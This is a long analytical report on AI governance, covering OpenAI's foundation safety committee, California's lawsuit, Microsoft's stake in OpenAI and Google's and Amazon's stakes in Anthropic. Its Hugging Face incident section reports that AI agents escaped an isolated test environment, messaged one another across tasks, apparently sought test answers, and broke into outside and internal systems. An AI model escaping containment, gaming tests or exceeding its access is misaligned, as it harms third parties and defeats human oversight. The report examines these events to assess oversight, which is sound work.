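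The safety committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found that by September the foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but still had no chief executive. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats the shortage of oversight staff as a possible breach of the agreement with California. Clause 13 is looser than this suggests. It requires the company to provide, free of charge, whatever staff, research and technology the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. If the committee has no staff, that is most likely because the foundation has not insisted on any. The foundation could fix this without asking a regulator or a court.

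### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped and attacked Hugging Face's systems over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to Hugging Face, the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to the test and accessed five customer datasets.

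The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities, and that they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems.

The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face matter more for judging the committee than the attack itself. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27 the staff handling an alert linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. It learned of the attack only after Hugging Face raised the alarm.

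OpenAI therefore had at least two chances to stop, in late June and early July, and the committee's authority over model development seems broad enough to have covered both. Not For Private Gain says the public does not know whether the committee played any part in these events, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures. If nobody told the committee, it needs a right to hear about such incidents quickly. If somebody did, the committee misjudged the danger or failed to get its way, and faster reports would not have helped.

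The agreement with California makes the first explanation quite plausible. Clause 10 gives Kolter, as the committee's chair, all the information that the company's board regularly receives, and anything else about safety and security that reaches the board. It does not entitle him to information that never gets that far. If OpenAI's engineers dealt with the June alert among themselves, clause 10 would not have required anyone to tell him about it.

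The committee's best-known power, to halt the release of a model, would not have helped either, because OpenAI had not released these models and the harm happened during testing. The committee would have had to rely on its broader right of approval over safety and security, which is defined in a contract OpenAI has not published. A rule requiring the committee's consent before any test of dangerous abilities begins, or resumes after a failure, would fit this kind of risk better.

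OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation into the incident. According to CNMO科技, Kolter had not commented on it publicly by September 10, and OpenAI had not answered reporters' questions about his position. In October a dispute broke out over OpenAI's abrupt firing of safety staff who had worked on the investigation. Three of them published a letter answering allegations about why they were fired, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The firings may have been unrelated to what the staff found, but an overseer of the investigation should know why the company removed some of the investigators and be able to object.

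Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. No outside guardian seems to have prevented any of these incidents. OpenAI's case differs because, nine months before the attack, its foundation had signed an agreement giving it authority over this kind of decision.

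### California takes the foundation to court

When California Attorney General Bonta let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead, he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, little more than a year later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It names as defendants both the company and the foundation that oversees it.

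Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by handing over little beyond blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

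No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

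The reply about other developers is fair, but it does not explain why OpenAI resumed the tests in July. OpenAI's practical steps are a better answer. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on its premises and evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. It has also asked California's governor for stricter safety rules, including independent audits. Outside assessors could give the committee the expert help it seems to lack, provided they report to the committee as well as to management.

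The suit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, so it may never resolve what the committee's approval right covers or whether the directors followed clause 8. It suggests, though, that the agreement has not given Bonta the information he wants. Clause 18 provides for regular meetings between his office, the foundation and the company, and for timely information about OpenAI's operations, but he has had to use subpoenas and still complains that the company is withholding information.

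The penalties alone would hardly change OpenAI's behavior. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so counting 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants would bring $400,000 in penalties. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misled customer as one. The orders Bonta wants would matter more, because a judge could require specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them. His suit also weakens the objection that attorneys general will lack the will to act, though he acted only after the attack.

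### The annual report and Musk's lawsuit

Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon after the restructuring's first anniversary, in late October 2026. None appears to have come out by early December. The clause sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it still has until the end of the year. Anthropic, which made no such agreement with a regulator, has already published its first public benefit report, with a commentary by its trustees.

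A late report would matter less than one that discloses little. Claims Journal points out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides which benefits and harms to report. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model, how the committee learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, and how much money and staff it has. It also wants to know whether OpenAI still stands by its old promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence.

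Musk's lawsuit has so far revealed more about the committee than OpenAI's own reporting. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, sued it and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The trial made Kolter answer questions under oath and revealed the directors' interests in OpenAI's suppliers. The case has not undone the restructuring. The foundation added more directors in July and September 2026, and California still treated the foundation and the public benefit corporation as separate organisations in its November complaint.

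### What a stock market listing would do to the foundation's powers

Listing OpenAI's ordinary shares would not in itself take any power from the foundation, which would still appoint every director through its special shares. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the foundation could sell its whole economic stake and keep control of the board. Like Anthropic's trustees, it would then have much less to lose from a delayed release, which might make it a better guardian. But nine of its directors would still sit on the company's board.

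The danger is that OpenAI's bankers or new investors will ask for weaker foundation rights as a condition of a successful listing. The company could not grant this alone, because clause 7 requires the foundation's approval for changes that weaken the foundation's shares. Clause 19 also requires the foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a material change. These clauses are good protection against a quiet change, but they depend on the foundation's directors being willing to refuse, and most of those directors would also be responsible for the listing's success.

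The committee's approval right is less secure than the foundation's votes because it comes from a contract between the foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would remain in force after a listing. OpenAI could do this by publishing the contract with its prospectus, as Anthropic did with its trust agreement, and by putting the approval right into the company's charter.

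Public shareholders would also make these powers harder to use. If OpenAI were listed and the committee halted an important model, investors might hear about it within days and the share price could fall sharply. Clause 8 would still forbid the directors to consider that fall. But employees hold shares too, and in 2023, when OpenAI had no public shareholders, its staff and backers forced the board to reverse its decision within four days.

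## What Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has changed

Microsoft was the most important of those backers, although it had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board in 2023. It first invested in 2019, so it provides the longest available record of whether a large investor without control can change what an AI developer does.

### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only supplier of computing power, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI said at the time that it could have built a product to cover its costs, but that this would have changed its focus, so it would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Microsoft received an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and invested another $10 billion in 2023.

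Microsoft's funding gave it the most leverage over OpenAI before it had paid the money, because it could still withhold it. Semafor reported during the crisis of November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, much of it as credit for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, puts the total commitment at $13.0 billion, of which Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026, leaving it little to withhold.

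In return, Microsoft received a capped share of OpenAI's profits. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. Elon Musk's lawyers produced the memo at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, a footnote provided for the figure to rise by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling it in four years. The profit share gave Microsoft a strong reason to want OpenAI to sell as much as possible.

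Being OpenAI's only supplier of computing gave Microsoft more power than its profit share did, because OpenAI had nowhere else to train its models. Altman's remark about being "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers dates from this period. But Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that the company could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams were short of computing. He called the decision a "one-way door". In an April 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more valuable company.

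Nadella therefore wanted rights to whatever OpenAI invented. The licence let Microsoft keep selling products built on OpenAI's existing models even if OpenAI fell apart. "We are below them, above them, around them," he told a magazine in November 2023. The American Bazaar reported that, when questioned about this at the trial, he said he had been trying to reassure customers that they could count on Microsoft. Customers had reason to be reassured, because Microsoft could do without OpenAI's board.

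### The clause on artificial general intelligence

One term favoured OpenAI by limiting Microsoft's commercial rights to technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and the most powerful systems would then stay with the nonprofit. Fortune (2025) described the clause as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and said Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

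A later agreement greatly weakened the AGI clause. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces its wording through OpenAI's announcements and press reports. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But according to The Information, a 2023 agreement between the companies counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn its first investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion.

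Under that definition, the clause mainly determined when Microsoft would have been paid enough, which made it nearly useless as a safety measure. A model that could break into well-protected computer systems would be dangerous whether or not it could earn anyone $100 billion, and OpenAI could not have used the clause to keep such a model from Microsoft.

### The October 2025 settlement and what came after

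OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation to restructure in 2025, partly because the 2019 partnership restricted how it could raise capital. The two companies reached a settlement that October and amended it in April 2026.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Capped profit share, equivalent to 32.5% before recent funding rounds | About 27%, without a cap | About 25% at the end of June 2026 |
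| Computing supply | Exclusive until January 2025, then a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; OpenAI buys $250 billion more of Azure services | Azure remains the primary cloud |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Mainly through Azure | Access for other companies' software only through Azure until AGI | Any cloud, with new products normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Until AGI | Models and products through 2032, including those after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
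| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an independent panel | No longer affects OpenAI's payments |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue | Until the panel confirms AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI (2025) announced the settlement jointly with Microsoft. Nearly all of the published terms are commercial. They mention safety only in saying that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement does not define. The settlement also let OpenAI release models with openly downloadable weights if they met certain capability criteria. This suggests that Microsoft's earlier rights had limited such releases, although OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August.

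Microsoft used its leverage over the restructuring to obtain a stake worth $135 billion, a longer licence and a very large cloud contract. Nothing in the terms suggests that it asked for more caution. It may have left safety to the two attorneys general because they were already pressing for it, and they used their own leverage to secure the foundation's powers.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's business then weakened quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI announced new investors, including Amazon, whose cloud service is Azure's main rival. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that day that the announcements did not change their October terms. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, recalls that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. According to Index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in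 an April memo that the partnership limited the company's reach among business customers.

On April 27 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said its own payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The payments reportedly stop at $38 billion, a cap OpenAI would reach after earning $190 billion if it pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue.

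The end of the clause matters for safety because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology now ends in 2032, regardless of how powerful the technology has become.

New shares have reduced Microsoft's stake to about 25%, according to its annual report, so the 27% in news reports that July was already out of date. The stake fell by less than OpenAI's $122 billion funding round alone might suggest, perhaps because Microsoft took part in that round, as Verdict reported, or because some of the money had yet to arrive. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cited a July 31 Financial Times report that Amazon had completed its investment. If Amazon's last $35 billion came after June, Microsoft's stake would be about a percentage point lower than in the annual report. The November funding round would reduce it by only another 0.2 points. As of December 2026, Microsoft probably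 holds 24% or 25%, worth around $300 billion at the November valuation.

None of this lets Microsoft choose a director, because the foundation appoints them all. Its remaining influence comes from business between the two companies, which depend heavily on each other. OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that it brought in another $10 billion the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Microsoft earned from Xbox. An analysis cited by Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft could hurt OpenAI badly by cutting it off, but investors would notice the damage to Microsoft within one quarter. Microsoft also earns less whenever OpenAI runs or sells fewer models, so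 a long pause for safety would cost it money too.

### November 2023, day by day

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had prepared a report for the outside directors, and he testified at the 2026 trial about his part in what followed (Piedmont Exedra). McCauley testified that the directors were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also described growing doubts that the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

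On Friday, November 17, the four other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. A few hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

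On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Nearly the whole staff signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

On Tuesday, Altman negotiated the terms of his return and consulted Microsoft's executives about who should sit on the new board. The two sides reached a deal that night. Altman came back as chief executive, at first without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new board then gave Microsoft the non-voting observer seat that Microsoft later gave up.

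### Microsoft, the employees and the board's own mistakes

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. Other companies were also trying to recruit them, but only Microsoft had both the computers OpenAI's models ran on and a licence to the models, so a team that moved there could continue much the same work. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear," and Courthouse News reports that he added, "We have agency." The directors could not threaten to withhold the technology from Microsoft, because Microsoft already had contractual rights to it.

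Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Signing the letter carried little risk because Microsoft had promised them jobs, and they could have lost both salary and shares if they stayed and OpenAI collapsed. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

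Not everyone who signed did so for money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a court report carried by Sarkari Forms. She saw Microsoft's offer as a threat and supported Altman's return to avoid it. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many employees would happily have moved.

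The board also did much to defeat itself. It told neither its staff nor its largest investor what Altman had supposedly lied about, so people had to choose between a popular chief executive and an unexplained decision. Nadella said he never received a specific reason beyond the board's public statement, and at the trial he called its handling "amateur city". He had an interest in saying so, but the board had plainly failed to prepare, since it lost the support of its own chief scientist within three days.

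Microsoft's job offer probably explains why the board gave way in days. Without it, several hundred people would have had to find new jobs separately, and some would have reconsidered leaving. But Microsoft did not start the revolt, and a well-prepared board might have survived the offer.

The law firm WilmerHale, working for OpenAI's new board, conducted the later review that blamed a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. The review deserves some caution because the new directors owed their seats to the outcome of the crisis and OpenAI published only a summary. Still, McCauley's evidence also begins with the chief executive's alleged dishonesty. But trust and safety are less separate than the review suggests, because a part-time board depends on the chief executive to tell it whether a model is safe and can't oversee safety if it can't believe him.

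### What the trial revealed about Microsoft and the directors

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose, and the case made private messages public. The most useful are texts from November 21, 2023, among Altman, Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. An unredacted version of the thread, which GeekWire described in detail, includes the names of more than a dozen possible directors.

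Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, as a candidate for OpenAI's board. Nadella pointed out that another candidate, the video game executive Bing Gordon, had been on Amazon's board for years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither became an OpenAI director. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the next year.

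Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. When Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, Smith objected that Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was too risky a choice because he was "so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the deal, and asked whether the others could too. Nadella asked to call Summers that night, and Summers ultimately got the seat.

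Musk's lawyers argued that the thread shows how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He also testified that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Redmond Channel Partner (2026). OpenAI denied abandoning its mission and said Musk was using the case to damage a rival.

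Nadella is right that he had no veto. But a chief executive does not normally ask an outside investor whether it can "live with" the people who will supervise him. Altman asked because he needed Microsoft's goodwill, so its preferences mattered even though no contract required him to consider them.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up, by which he apparently meant the company collapsing. This was a reasonable worry that week, but it meant Microsoft was looking for directors who would keep the company stable, and a director who halts an important model can look like a source of instability.

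KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The ruling does not make the texts less informative about how Microsoft used its position.

### The model that Microsoft tried out in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Campbell testified that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, into its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she was concerned that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports.

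When The New York Times asked about the tests in 2024, a Microsoft spokesman first denied that they had used OpenAI's technology. He later said that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them afterwards.

This is the clearest case of Microsoft affecting a safety decision. Microsoft already had the model and used it, without putting any pressure on OpenAI. An approval that comes after users have tried the model has little value as a check, even if nobody was harmed.

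NeuronFeed, a news digest, lists the release in India among the concerns that led the board to dismiss Altman. It is a weak source for the directors' motives, but its claim is compatible with the WilmerHale review if their anger was about learning of the release late.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but neither the agreement with California nor the published summaries of the Microsoft contract specify whether it could also stop Microsoft from releasing a model it had already received. This remains a problem because Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. A sentence in the licence making every release conditional on the committee's approval would resolve it.

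### What Britain's competition authority decided

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began looking into the partnership in December 2023, weeks after the crisis, and announced its conclusion in March 2025. British merger law distinguishes several degrees of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy without dictating it. The next is de facto control, which an investor has when it determines the company's policy in practice, even if it holds a minority of the votes. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger.

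The authority found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a good deal of it, but had not gained de facto control, so there was no merger to review. It took into account that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power after the January 2025 changes, and it warned that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

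This is the most careful independent judgement on the relationship, and it found that Microsoft was more than a passive investor but did not control OpenAI. Microsoft's accounts are consistent with that finding, since they use the method for investments that a company can influence significantly but doesn't control. However, the authority examined who controls commercial policy, not who decides whether a model is safe, and the two questions could have different answers in a company under commercial pressure.

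### Did Microsoft steer decisions about safety?

The case that Microsoft's stake has changed OpenAI rests mostly on the events of November 2023. Microsoft helped defeat the only board that has ever dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, and its executives then helped choose the replacement directors without looking for anyone who knew about safety. Every later director knows how that dispute ended. One who wants to stop a profitable model may expect Microsoft to side with management and may decide not to try, which would leave no record of Microsoft's influence.

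Campbell's account of how OpenAI changed also carries some weight. She said that when she joined, the company was focused on research and people there commonly discussed safety, but that over time it became more like a product company. OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money in 2019 to avoid that change. But she accepted under cross-examination that building AGI probably required a great deal of funding, and OpenAI would have faced pressure to sell products whoever had supplied the money.

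The counterargument is that nobody has produced an example of Microsoft asking OpenAI to release a model sooner, drop a safeguard or cut its safety staff. Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to look for one and obtained years of internal emails and texts, but the exhibits that attracted attention at the trial were about money, dependence and the choice of directors. Kolter testified that nobody resisted the safety committee's delays, which would be surprising if Microsoft regularly demanded faster releases.

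On this evidence, Microsoft influenced who governed OpenAI and probably made its directors more reluctant to challenge Altman, but there is no good reason to think it decided particular safety questions inside the company. There is even less support for the idea that a large backer makes an AI developer more cautious, since there is no known case of Microsoft slowing OpenAI down for the sake of safety. The most promising candidate was the joint safety board, which Microsoft bypassed.

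Microsoft would have less power in a similar dispute today, because OpenAI now buys computing from several suppliers and Microsoft has much more revenue to lose if OpenAI breaks up. But an offer from Microsoft to hire the staff would be almost as credible as before, since the licence still has six years to run. OpenAI's other backers could now make offers of their own.

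## What Google and Amazon gain by investing in or owning an AI lab

Google owns DeepMind and holds a large stake in Anthropic, so its record shows what one company gets from owning a lab and from investing in one. Amazon develops its own models, called Nova, and has a position at Anthropic similar to Google's. Neither company has a vote on general matters at Anthropic.

### What the two companies hold in Anthropic

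At the listing price of $83 a share, Amazon's 1.94 billion Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion about $147 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, using figures from the final prospectus). Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, so their combined gain on paper was about $257 billion.

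Amazon's $18 billion consists of $8 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Some of the notes have not converted because Amazon's agreement with Anthropic limits Amazon to 12% ownership. If they all converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company.

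Amazon has a 14.6% stake in Anthropic despite a 12% cap, most likely because the two percentages use different totals. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, including those Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon holds 10.7% of that total, which is below the cap. Google's cap is 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic, but waiving them would not give either company a vote.

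Google added to its stake on the day the offering closed. Anthropic (2026) lists it among seven companies that together bought $26.0 billion of non-voting partner shares at the listing price. Anthropic does not say how much each company bought, but Lichtenberg puts Google's purchase at about $10 billion. The purchase used up part of an earlier commitment. Nolan (2026) reported that Google had committed up to $40 billion in April, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. According to Zinner, Anthropic could still call on $20 billion of that commitment before the listing and $10 billion afterwards.

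That last $10 billion is available until December 2030, on conditions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) says Anthropic must meet targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months and requirements tied to certain computing contracts with other companies. Anthropic says it has exceeded such revenue targets in the past. Rijo found that the targets are blacked out in the published contract, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they are.

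### Why they accept shares without votes

Non-voting partner shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon cannot get votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary. If Amazon and Google both sold all their shares, the buyers would have roughly 15% of the general vote, and the founders would keep their majority.

Amazon's threat to sell its shares might matter more than the votes a sale would create. Amazon holds about 1.7 times as many Anthropic shares as were sold in the whole public offering, so a quick sale would push the price down and hurt employees who own stock. It would also hurt Amazon, which would be selling at the falling price.

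Giving up votes makes it easier for Google and Amazon to argue that they do not control a competitor. According to Data Center Dynamics, in 2025 Google had no votes at Anthropic, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. By then, the US Justice Department had dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement with Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997, when Microsoft also took non-voting shares in a rival.

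Google and Amazon also gain in ways that don't require votes. When a business customer chooses Claude over Google's Gemini, Google loses a sale, but it may still earn rent for the chips that run Claude and a fee if the customer bought through Google's cloud. It also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it shares in any value the sale adds to the company. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about $14.6 billion, or about 44% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic is also the largest user of Trainium, the chip Amazon designed as an alternative to Nvidia's.

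### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Of this, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, and some payments run until 2045 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

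The terms differ a good deal between suppliers. SpaceXAI in the table is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Until | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after the same kind of breach by Amazon |
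| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After such a breach; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus. This puts pressure on safety decisions even if no supplier raises the subject. Across all its commitments, Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, 2026, or $5.9 billion a month. Its third-quarter revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month. If a dangerous flaw made Anthropic hold back a new model and its revenue fell by a fifth for six months, it would lose about $6.8 billion at the third-quarter rate, and its computing bills would not fall.

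Anthropic could afford a delay of that length. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing. A pause of several years in training new models would be harder to afford, because it would have to keep paying for the chips it had ordered to train them. The trust's directors would face the same bills as the founders.

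### How a supplier without votes could apply pressure

A supplier that wanted something from Anthropic could use prices to pressure it. Anthropic's long contracts limit this, but the company keeps needing more computing power than it has ordered, and it told investors that capacity bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more". A supplier could refuse to sell it extra chips on good terms, leaving it to pay more elsewhere. A cloud company could also raise its fee for reselling Claude or promote its own models more heavily to the same customers.

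Deliberate delay would be harder to detect. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". If Google delivered a batch of chips three months late, Anthropic might not be able to tell whether Google was short of chips or punishing it.

The conditions on future financing reward growth. If Anthropic postponed a model for safety reasons and missed a revenue target, Google could defer money that Anthropic was counting on. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Neither condition concerns safety, but both make caution slightly more expensive. The listing has weakened this pressure, because Google's remaining $10 billion is less than a tenth of what Anthropic has just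 raised. A younger company with little cash might have depended on that money.

Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of notes as rent instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic about $430 million more in the first year. The contract defines the events that lead to the higher rate, so Broadcom could not impose it merely because it disliked one of Anthropic's decisions.

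Refusing to supply Anthropic at all would do the most damage, but it would also cost the supplier the most. It would probably breach the contract and release Anthropic from its minimum payments. Amazon would lose about $11 billion of revenue a year, and a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost it another $16 billion. Google would lose about $16.5 billion a year. But Google has somewhat more to gain from a weaker Anthropic than Amazon does, since Gemini is one of the few models Claude's customers could switch to.

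Anthropic also buys computing power from several suppliers, so no single supplier can stop its work. This protects it better over a year than over a week, because Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips need different software, and with chips scarce there may be no spare capacity to move to.

### Two cases that come close

Nobody has documented Google or Amazon asking Anthropic to release a model sooner, drop a safeguard or weaken its safety framework. The nearest case is a dispute in early 2026 with the Pentagon, which wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would have made it hard for military contractors to do business with it.

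Investors were alarmed. They assured Anthropic of their support but wanted it to find a solution, and some complained that Dario Amodei had antagonised officials, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Amodei discussed the matter with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, but Reuters did not report that Jassy asked him to give up the bans. Albergotti's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026) reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in his meeting with Hegseth. This may be weak evidence of Amazon's view, because another investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to keep quiet. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia did object to the Pentagon's move.

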